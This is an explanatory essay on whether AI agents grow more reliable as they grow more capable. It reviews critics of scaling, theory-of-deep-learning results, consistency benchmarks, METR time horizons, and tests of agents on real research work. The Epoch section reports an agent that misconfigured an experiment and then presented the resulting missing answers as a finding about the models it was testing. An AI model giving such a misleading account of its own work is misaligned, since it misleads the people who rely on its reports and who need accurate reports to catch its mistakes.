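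Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks current AI lacks experience. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes a chapter in which he and David Silver of Google DeepMind argue for "data that is generated by the agent interacting with its environment". Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models imitate what people say without getting feedback on whether it worked. Developers do train these models with reinforcement learning, but only before release, and the weights normally stay fixed during use. Sutton wants agents to keep learning for as long as they run.

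Sutton's best-known method, temporal-difference learning, shows how this could work. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things will turn out from each situation s. After every step it makes a small correction:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, γ sets how much the future counts and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a refund agent rates a settled case at 10, but the customer comes back angry, which it rates at 2. With no reward, γ = 1 and α = 0.1, its estimate for settling a case that way falls from 10 to 9.2. After enough complaints, the agent would settle such cases differently without waiting for engineers to notice the problem.

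An agent that corrects its own mistakes could become more reliable with use. But it would also change slightly every day, and Pan and colleagues argue that test evidence is no longer valid once the model changes. New learning can also overwrite old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Sutton disagrees with Marcus about building core knowledge into AI systems. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten systems that rely on knowledge built in by people. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, treats this view as the clearest statement of the case for scaling. Sutton is closer to Amodei on the importance of computing power, and the two differ mainly over where the data should come from.

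François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. If one system masters a new job after ten examples and another needs ten million, they may end up equally skilled, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. This matters for reliability because developers can't supply ten million examples of a situation they didn't foresee.

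Chollet would build systems that write small programs to fit what they observe. A typical puzzle in the original ARC shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A program can search through combinations of simple operations, such as reflecting or recolouring, for one that fits every pair. Choosing from 50 operations at each of six steps gives 50⁶, or about 16 billion, combinations, so Chollet would use a neural network to suggest where to look. The search produces a program that people can read and that gives the same result each time, although the rule it found may still be wrong. Chollet co-founded a laboratory, Ndea, in 2025 to pursue this approach.

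Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the idea that existing methods can't produce this kind of learning at all. But Chollet's definition also accounts for earlier practice, and a score doesn't show how many similar games the model was trained on. The performance also wasn't very robust, since it depended heavily on the software around the model.

### What researchers thought in early 2025

Other researchers share the four critics' doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

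About 20% of the survey's 475 respondents were students. Academia was the main affiliation of 67%, and 19% worked in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning. Of these, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned at a human level, which is closer to Marcus's view than to Sutton's.

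The survey is weak evidence about reliability, because it asked about AGI. A respondent might have expected scaling to produce a very dependable system that still couldn't do most human work, or a capable one that made too many mistakes. AAAI published the results in March 2025, before the mathematical proofs and agent results of 2026, and some respondents may have changed their minds since. Respondents who doubted that scaling alone would be enough could also have thought that present methods need only modest additions.

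### Building without a theory

The second argument is that developers of neural networks mostly have to test them to find out when they will fail, whereas engineers in older fields can often work this out from a design. This complaint would still apply if one of the four critics built exactly what he wanted.

Worden shows why this matters with an imaginary calculator that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, they confirm only 120 entries in the table, whereas the same tests on an ordinary calculator would confirm a simple theory of how it multiplies, which also covers every other multiplication. Worden thinks a neural network is like the table, because the only complete account of it is a list of billions of weights. He would therefore surround the network with software that engineers do understand and that can veto its actions,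 much as rails let the designers of a locomotive ignore fields and beaches. In practice, this puts him close to the engineers who favour containment.

The example proves less than Worden thinks. Testers who picked sums at random could estimate how often the table is wrong without any theory, as long as users asked for the same mix of sums. Theory becomes essential when the mix changes or when even one failure is unacceptable.

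Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, has long objected to building systems that nobody understands. TechSpot quotes him complaining that the "vast investments in scaling" had come without comparable efforts at understanding. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026) summarises a February podcast in which he said that AGI was still several major breakthroughs away.

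Russell's alternative is what he calls well-founded AI. Developers would assemble a system from parts with exact meanings, such as statements in logic and probability, and could then work out what the whole will do. A simple diagnostic program might use Bayes' rule:

P(disease | symptoms) = P(symptoms | disease) × P(disease) / P(symptoms)

Each term has a meaning that a doctor can check. If the program overestimates how common a disease is, a doctor can find that number and correct it, whereas no single weight in a large network has such a definite meaning. The main objection to Russell's approach is its record. Nguyen says that people could trace exactly what the symbolic systems of earlier decades did, but that those systems performed poorly outside carefully limited settings. Russell would have to show that well-founded systems can now compete with networks, or that people who use AI for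 high-stakes work should accept less capable systems.

Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, separates three kinds of rigour that people tend to confuse in this debate. Conceptual rigour means clear terms, and the dispute over whether AGI has arrived shows how little of it there is. Epistemic rigour means being able to reproduce, predict and explain results. Operational rigour means getting dependable performance in use through testing, monitoring and sound design. Operational rigour in aeronautics rests on a theory of flight, but in AI, Nguyen says, it "substitutes" for prior understanding.

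Medicine also uses treatments that nobody fully understands, so a lack of theory doesn't by itself make a field unreliable. Nguyen finds AI unusual because developers can train a system directly on the score that measures it. This lets them improve the system very quickly without knowing why it works, using a method that no doctor could try on patients. The method works well for abilities that a test can score, but he thinks it works badly for alignment, which depends on what a system must never do. The rare, severe failures that matter most for reliability present the same difficulty, because they barely affect an average score.

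### Alchemy, steam engines and bridges

The best-known argument over this took place in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi, then at Google, said in a speech at the field's main conference that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting an award for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht a decade earlier. Rahimi granted that alchemists had contributed to metallurgy, glassmaking and medicine, but noted that they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He said alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing services, but not for systems that affect health care and public debate. One of his examples was a network that stopped working because someone had changed how the underlying software rounded numbers. He wanted researchers to run more simple experiments and prove more simple theorems to explain such things.

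LeCun replied within days that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that working technology has usually come before its theory, as telescopes came before optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He added that researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than ten years because they lacked a theory, despite good evidence that they worked.

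LeCun was right about the order of events. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of what limits an engine's efficiency until 1824. But an engine can be useful without being reliable. Boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century, and more than a thousand people died when the steamboat Sultana's boilers blew up in 1865. In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Jesse Hoogland draws the opposite lesson from the same history, that engineers needed a scientific understanding of steam engines to prevent disasters.

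Boilers became safer through enforced rules and a good account of how boilers fail, which helped more than thermodynamics did. In the 1830s, investigators at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia burst test boilers on purpose, measured how iron weakens with heat and disproved popular explanations of the explosions, such as the idea that the water turned into hydrogen. Much of the remaining improvement came from safety valves, inspectors, insurers and eventually national design codes. If AI is similar, it may not need a complete theory of learning, but it will need more than the knowledge that a model usually works.

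Bridges are a hard case for Rahimi's side. Roman builders had no modern mechanics, yet some of their stone arches still stand because the builders used generous safety margins and shapes that had worked before. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had a leading theorist of suspension bridges, Leon Moisseiff, among its designers, but it twisted apart in a moderate gale in November 1940, four months after it opened. His calculations covered steady loads but not the way wind can set a thin, flexible deck in motion.

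Theory did give the bridge engineers a way to learn from the collapse. They could identify the effect that Moisseiff had left out, study it on scale models in wind tunnels and apply the result to every later suspension bridge. When a neural network fails, developers can add the case to its training, but they seldom learn anything so general. They also replace their models every few months and give the new ones work that no earlier model did, so they can't rely on the Roman method of repeating designs that have stood for years.

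### What the theory of deep learning can predict

Theory has made progress since 2017. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is starting to emerge, and they call it learning mechanics. They acknowledge that understanding "remains primitive", that developers still find their methods largely by trial and error, and that theory has little part in everyday practice. They attribute the difficulty to the complicated ways in which billions of weights interact. They don't think that networks are opaque in the usual sense, since anyone with the model can measure every weight at every step of training.

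One approach is to solve simplified networks exactly. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several tables of weights in turn and leaves out the steps that make ordinary networks more flexible. In the simplest two-layer case, the amount of a pattern the network has learned, u, grows at a rate proportional to u(s − u), where s is the pattern's strength in the data. Learning starts slowly, speeds up and levels off as u approaches s. A pattern one-tenth as strong takes roughly ten times as long to learn, so the network learns the strongest patterns first. Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before complex ones. This may partly explain why networks learn shortcuts, because the grass behind a cow is a strong, simple pattern.

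Researchers have also studied what happens as a network's layers become infinitely wide. The result depends on how small the network's initial output is. At one scale, the internal features barely change during training, and the network behaves almost like a much simpler statistical method. At a smaller scale, the features adapt to the data, as they do in useful networks. Developers can use this work to find good training settings on a small model and carry them over to a large one, which saves many expensive trial runs.

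The most widely used predictions come from scaling laws, which researchers found by experiment. They often take the form L = L₀ + aC^(−b), where L is the model's average prediction error, C is the amount of computation, L₀ is the error that no amount of computation removes, and a and b are constants estimated from smaller models. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation cuts the removable part of the error by about 11%. A company can calculate this before it pays to train a new model, but it can't use the formula to predict whether that model will misread a particular kind of invoice.

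These results are a good answer to Worden, who says that no one could ever build a workable theory of a large network because it would have to list all the weights. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules, and Simon and colleagues hope to describe networks in the same way.

But the comparison also shows why reliability is harder to predict than average performance. The odd movements of single molecules in a gas cancel out, but correct payments don't cancel out a wrong one. Learning mechanics deliberately favors accurate predictions of the average case over guarantees about the worst case, and *Quick Paper Review*, a response to the paper, describes it as a theory of important aspects of deep learning, not of the whole. Nguyen points out that there is still no generally reliable way to tell when an input is too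 unlike the training data, or to predict when a network will be robust.

### Why one argument can succeed without the other

LeCun accepts the argument that language models learn the wrong kind of thing, but he has publicly rejected the other argument. In 2017 he defended using neural networks before anyone had a theory of them. His own proposal, JEPA, is another large neural network, and even if it worked perfectly in every test, its developers still might not be able to say when it would fail. He wants systems that are "safe by design / not by fine-tuning", in the words of a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. People can read the limits on a planner's actions, but the planner checks those limits against descriptions that the network has learned. If the encoder gives a child and a traffic cone nearly the same description, a rule about children won't protect the child. Marcus's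 systems have a similar weak point wherever a network translates the world into symbols.

A theory could also show that present architectures are good enough. Suppose researchers worked out how varied a collection of photographs must be before a network relies on the cow rather than the grass, and the prediction also proved correct for language models and agents. Developers could then keep their current networks and calculate what training each job requires. The same theory might instead show that no practical amount of variety would be enough for some jobs, which would support Marcus, LeCun, Sutton and Chollet much more strongly than any list of failures.

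## Does reliability improve as capability does?

If the argument from training is right, each generation of models should be more dependable as well as more capable. Newer models fail less often at most tasks, but it is less clear how much they have improved at the high success rates that unsupervised work requires. Researchers have tested this by having models repeat the same tasks, giving them longer tasks, and counting their successes in real jobs.

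### The same task, five times

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two existing benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to search the web, handle files and combine several steps. In the second, τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so the team used only the other 26.

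Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed details such as field names and date formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and a language model checked the record of what the agent had done for broken rules. From all this they calculated twelve measures:

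| Concern | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Choice of actions | How similar the mix of actions is from one attempt to the next |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is |
| | Resources | How much the cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
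| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Wording | Accuracy on reworded tasks, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | The gap between stated confidence and actual success |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher confidence score than a failure |
| | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and result, which reflects both calibration and discrimination |
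| Severity | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | How serious the violations were when they happened |

Outcome consistency is the most important of these for anyone who wants to let an agent work unsupervised. If p is the agent's success rate on one task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. A success rate of 0.9 gives 0.64, and 0.99 gives 0.96. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. With only five attempts per task, an agent whose true success rate is 0.5 on every task would average about 0.2 instead of 0, because it would mostly succeed or mostly fail on some tasks by luck.

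Developers often report how many tasks a model solves at least once in k tries, which makes an agent look much better than counting the tasks it solves every time. If an agent succeeds on 90% of tries, its chance of at least one success in five is 99.999%, but its chance of five successes is only 0.9⁵, or 59%. One success is enough for a mathematician who can use a proof checker to discard the failures, but an airline needs the agent to succeed with every customer.

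### What changed in two years

Outcome consistency was low in all 15 models, and the most advanced ones didn't reliably do better on both benchmarks. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between attempts.

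Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well. Rewording caused more problems, although the newest models handled it modestly better. An agent can recover from a failed database call but still have trouble when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Robustness did not depend systematically on task difficulty.

Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. Newer models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount.

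Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months. The gain was moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA, possibly because the airline tasks are more structured. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, but their accuracy improved more than their reliability.

The researchers' public dashboard, Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, listed the same findings in late November 2026, with the firmer conclusion that scaling alone "will not solve the reliability problem". The evidence supports only the paper's weaker claim that better task performance may not be enough. The paper's models all predate GPT-6 Astra, and slow improvement up to mid-2026 doesn't rule out faster improvement from later training.

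### Objections to the Princeton results

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. On the airline test, a single task accounts for nearly 4% of the result. They also used only one scaffold for each benchmark and say that another could give qualitatively different results. Astra got different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two versions of the test software, which suggests that relying on one scaffold is a serious limitation.

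Where they could, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words, leaving mainly small numerical differences between runs. This probably made the models look more consistent. Developers often leave some randomness on because it can improve accuracy, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones tested.

The overall score is harder to defend. It is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report severity separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster. The similarity of an agent's routes and the similarity of its costs together make up two-ninths of the overall score. An agent that always got the right answer, coped with every disturbance and predicted its own success perfectly, but scored 0.7 for the similarity of its routes and 0.6 for the similarity of its costs, would score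 0.92 overall, though most customers wouldn't regard it as 8% unreliable.

Rabanser and colleagues answer that auditors need an agent to follow similar steps each time, because varied steps make compliance harder to check and can introduce new kinds of failure. They accept that variety may be welcome in creative work, and say that users can leave out this part of the score or change its weight. That is a reasonable reply for someone choosing an agent, but it doesn't make the overall trend a good measure of progress. Another two-ninths of the score measures how agents handle broken tools and changed formats, where most models had little room to improve because they were already close to the maximum. The low outcome consistency is better evidence than the nearly flat overall score.

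A more fundamental objection is that enough capability would make a separate measure of reliability redundant. The arithmetic supports this for outcome consistency. If an agent's average success rate A is above one-half, its outcome consistency is at least (2A − 1)², however its failures are spread across tasks. That minimum is only 0.04 for an agent that is 60% accurate, but 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency is not independent of it when accuracy is high.

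They reply that agents are still far short of the 99.9% to 99.999% reliability that autonomous, high-stakes work would need. Even a very accurate agent could be unacceptable if its few failures were severe.

### Measuring success by the length of the task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has produced the best-known evidence of rapid progress by measuring how success falls as tasks get longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, most of them in software, and then gave the tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 27-hour horizon has an even chance of completing work that takes a skilled person 27 hours, though it may finish much sooner.

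METR has had to keep adding harder tasks. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less. In episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026), METR's David Rein discussed Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

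A success rate of 50% is one that few employers would accept, so METR also publishes horizons at 80%. Both come from the same fitted curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × log₂(H / t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, H is the 50% horizon, and s is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Halving t adds s to the right-hand side.

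In this example, H is 27 hours and s is 0.6. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3 halvings, which cut 27 hours to about 5.4 hours. For 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 and the logarithm is 4.6, which gives 7.7 halvings and cuts 27 hours to about 8 minutes.

The slope of 0.6 is only an illustration, but it is close to a real case. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope just under 0.6. Small differences in the slope have a large effect at high success rates:

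| Success rate | Slope 0.5 | Slope 0.6 | Slope 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 4.0 hours | 5.4 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 8 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 99.9% | 7 seconds | 33 seconds | 1.7 minutes |

The 99% figure is an extrapolation. The slope depends largely on results from tasks that a model passes only some of the time, and the formula extends it to tasks that the model almost always passes. To check a 1% failure rate directly, METR would need many hundreds of attempts at short tasks. It would also need an almost perfect test, because if 2% of the tasks had faulty answer keys, no model could reach 99% at any length. The figure also depends on the choice of formula. If the formula used a constant chance of error per minute, the 99% horizon would be more than 20 minutes.

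### Statistical doubts about the horizons

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the formula has the right shape. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take with a flexible curve. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in this collection was hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one.

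This makes it much easier for a model's horizon to rise from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. It also undermines the 8-minute figure, which falls in the middle of the flat stretch. If success there is almost the same at every length, a tiny change in the measured rate could move the 99% horizon from one end of the stretch to the other. Fithian's analysis predates METR's November tasks, so it applies more to the short end of the scale than to 27 hours.

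The human times are another source of doubt. METR took the average time of the people who completed each task and treated it as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less certain. If METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some people couldn't finish are harder than the recorded times suggest. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect the doubling time.

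Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, doubts that any such scale can show how fast AI is improving. He thinks a benchmark can rank models but can't show how many times better one is than another. He considers a higher hit rate "mere icing on the cake" where any success would be transformative, as in scientific breakthroughs. This helps explain how systems that fail often could still produce the mathematical results of 2026. The hit rate matters far more in work where every failure does some harm.

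Suppose, though, that the curve is right and its slope stays the same as models improve. The horizons for all success rates, including 50% and 99%, would then grow at the same pace. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of the horizons would multiply the odds of success on a given task by 1.8, so failures on short tasks would fall tenfold in a little under four doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen about every 14 months. This would support the argument from training, but only if the slope does stay the same.

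A time horizon also doesn't show whether failures are scattered across tasks or concentrated in some, so METR's figures and the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found can both be right.

### OpenAI's own research

METR's main results come from tasks with clear goals and checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found weaker results on work that needs more judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

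In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. According to the figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the success rate roughly doubled in seven months on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight hours. The last two rows below are rough estimates made by fitting a curve like METR's to the two results for each month.

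| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the capability of OpenAI's agents improved much faster than their reliability. As the slope fell from about 0.7 to under 0.5, the length of task they could do half the time grew 2.6-fold, while the length they could do 80% of the time hardly grew.

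That inference is fragile because it rests on two data points for each month. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, more than twice March's. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give their agents, so if they assigned harder ones as the agents improved, the figures understate the progress.

Agents' success depended more on the type of task than on its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls this pattern a jagged frontier. Agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's conclusion that "humans are still central to AI development".

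### Do the charts overstate dependable performance?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam used these data to dispute the best-known forecasts of AI progress. He compared the horizons that benchmarks predict with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, all at 80% success. For matching models, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons from AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, were more than 110 times as long as either company's. For the most advanced models in September, he put the predicted horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure for OpenAI's agents, which works out to about 12 minutes.

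Naam also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He doesn't accuse the forecasters of carelessness, since until recently nobody outside the companies had data on ordinary work. Benchmarks tend to use tidier problems because a program has to be able to grade them.

Naam lists three objections from critics in an addendum. One is that he took his predicted horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, and converted them into METR's units. His 26.7 hours at 80% success is almost the same as the longest horizon METR measured at 50%. With a slope of 0.6, METR's own result would be about 5.4 hours at 80%, or 27 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133. That is still a very large gap, but the conversion accounts for most of the larger number.

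Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had published less, and he calls its secrecy irresponsible. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence and concluded that AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. While it does, outsiders can't tell whether the company is far ahead.

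The objection about impossible tasks is the most damaging to Naam's choice of an 80% threshold. Some real assignments can't succeed, perhaps because the idea is wrong or the necessary data doesn't exist. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length are impossible. An agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With a slope of 0.6, this alone would make the 80% horizon five times shorter. Human researchers given the same assignments would also look unreliable. A fair test would have people attempt a sample of the same tasks, as METR does. OpenAI's success rates have no such comparison.

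Impossible tasks could explain part of the gap, but they don't explain why agents do so much better at monitoring than at writing code, unless a far larger share of the coding tasks than of the monitoring tasks were impossible. Naam's central point, that agents are less dependable at work than their benchmark results suggest, is better supported than his ratios.

### Work that an employer would accept

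Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to find out in October by giving six models 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded each result against a list of requirements they would also apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

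Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise work of that quality from an employee. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones.

Some of the failures would have been difficult for a busy manager to spot. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow but still produced a cluttered chart. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement.

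In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) notes the same change in the newest models. He calls Fable 5.2 almost an AGI by his own definition and says its unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Fewer simple errors would help an employer, but a mistaken judgement in a polished report can take longer to find than a wrong date.

In Epoch's second round, published in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's leading model gained 17 points in about a month and OpenAI's gained none. Models with similar measured capability can evidently differ greatly in how much of a real job they get right.

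Epoch's test measures the quality of a model's work but not how often the model can repeat it, and 11 tasks from one research group are a small sample. The selection also makes the models look slightly worse than they are. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. That success rate is good enough for a simple chart because the person who asked for it can usually see at once whether it is right.

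## Do errors accumulate over long tasks, or can they be corrected?

An agent doing a day's work may take thousands of steps, and one early mistake can spoil everything that depends on it. Yann LeCun's best-known objection to language models is that this is almost certain to happen. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun supposes that every token has a small chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

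P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. On a slide for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) concluded that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", auto-regressive being the technical word for writing each token on the basis of the earlier ones.

The same formula works for an agent if n is the number of actions. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of completing 100 actions without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the chance of completing 1,000 is about one in 23,000. An even chance of completing a million requires an error rate of about seven in ten million.

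### What the argument assumes

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the premises. A post on a Stanford website, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), lists three premises: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model that has gone wrong never recovers. LeCun states at least one of these openly. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of the slide with the words "assuming independence of errors".

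Some kinds of work clearly allow recovery from errors. A program that checks mathematical proofs rejects invalid steps, so a model that takes a wrong turn loses time but can't carry the mistake into the finished proof. Tests also catch errors in code, though less reliably. Gorman (2026), a software trainer, describes this in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* with two numbers: C, the chance that the model gets a step right, and P, the chance that a check catches an error before it spreads. The chance that a step ends up right is then C + (1 − C)P. If C is 99% and P is 90%, this chance is 99.9%, and an agent completes 100 steps 90% of the time instead of 37%. At 1,000 steps, though, the success rate is back to 37%, so catching nine errors in ten only makes the feasible task ten times longer. Gorman doubts that checks good enough for very long unattended work would be worth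 their cost, and expects people to stay involved.

Models are worse at recovering from errors without an external signal. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), they reliably fix a mistake when told that someone else made it, but miss the same mistake in their own output. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder for them to fix. If so, stronger models would make fewer mistakes but correct a smaller share of them.

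The assumption that every token is equally likely to be wrong is also doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. Grammar and the surrounding words largely determine the rest. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer matter, each with a 1% chance of error, and the others are practically safe, the answer is right 40% of the time, about ten thousand times as often as LeCun's formula implies. The paper also suggests that the number of important tokens may stop growing as a text gets longer, in which case reliability would stop falling. It describes its account as a synthesis, and nobody has yet measured all the quantities involved on a single benchmark. The account also suits some tasks less well than others, because an agent that handles 1,000 refund requests has to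 make at least 1,000 decisions, while a long essay may depend on only a handful.

Even if all of LeCun's premises were true, the formula could support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it round to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s when each step succeeds with probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model has an even chance of completing a task of length H = 69 steps when its per-step accuracy p is 99%, and H = 693 steps when p is 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on an ordinary benchmark, makes the task it can complete at those odds about ten times longer.

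### An agent's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to METR's time-horizon data. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. On this model, METR's 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life, as in radioactive decay. If the half-life is H, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/H), so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, for example from 50% to 25%.

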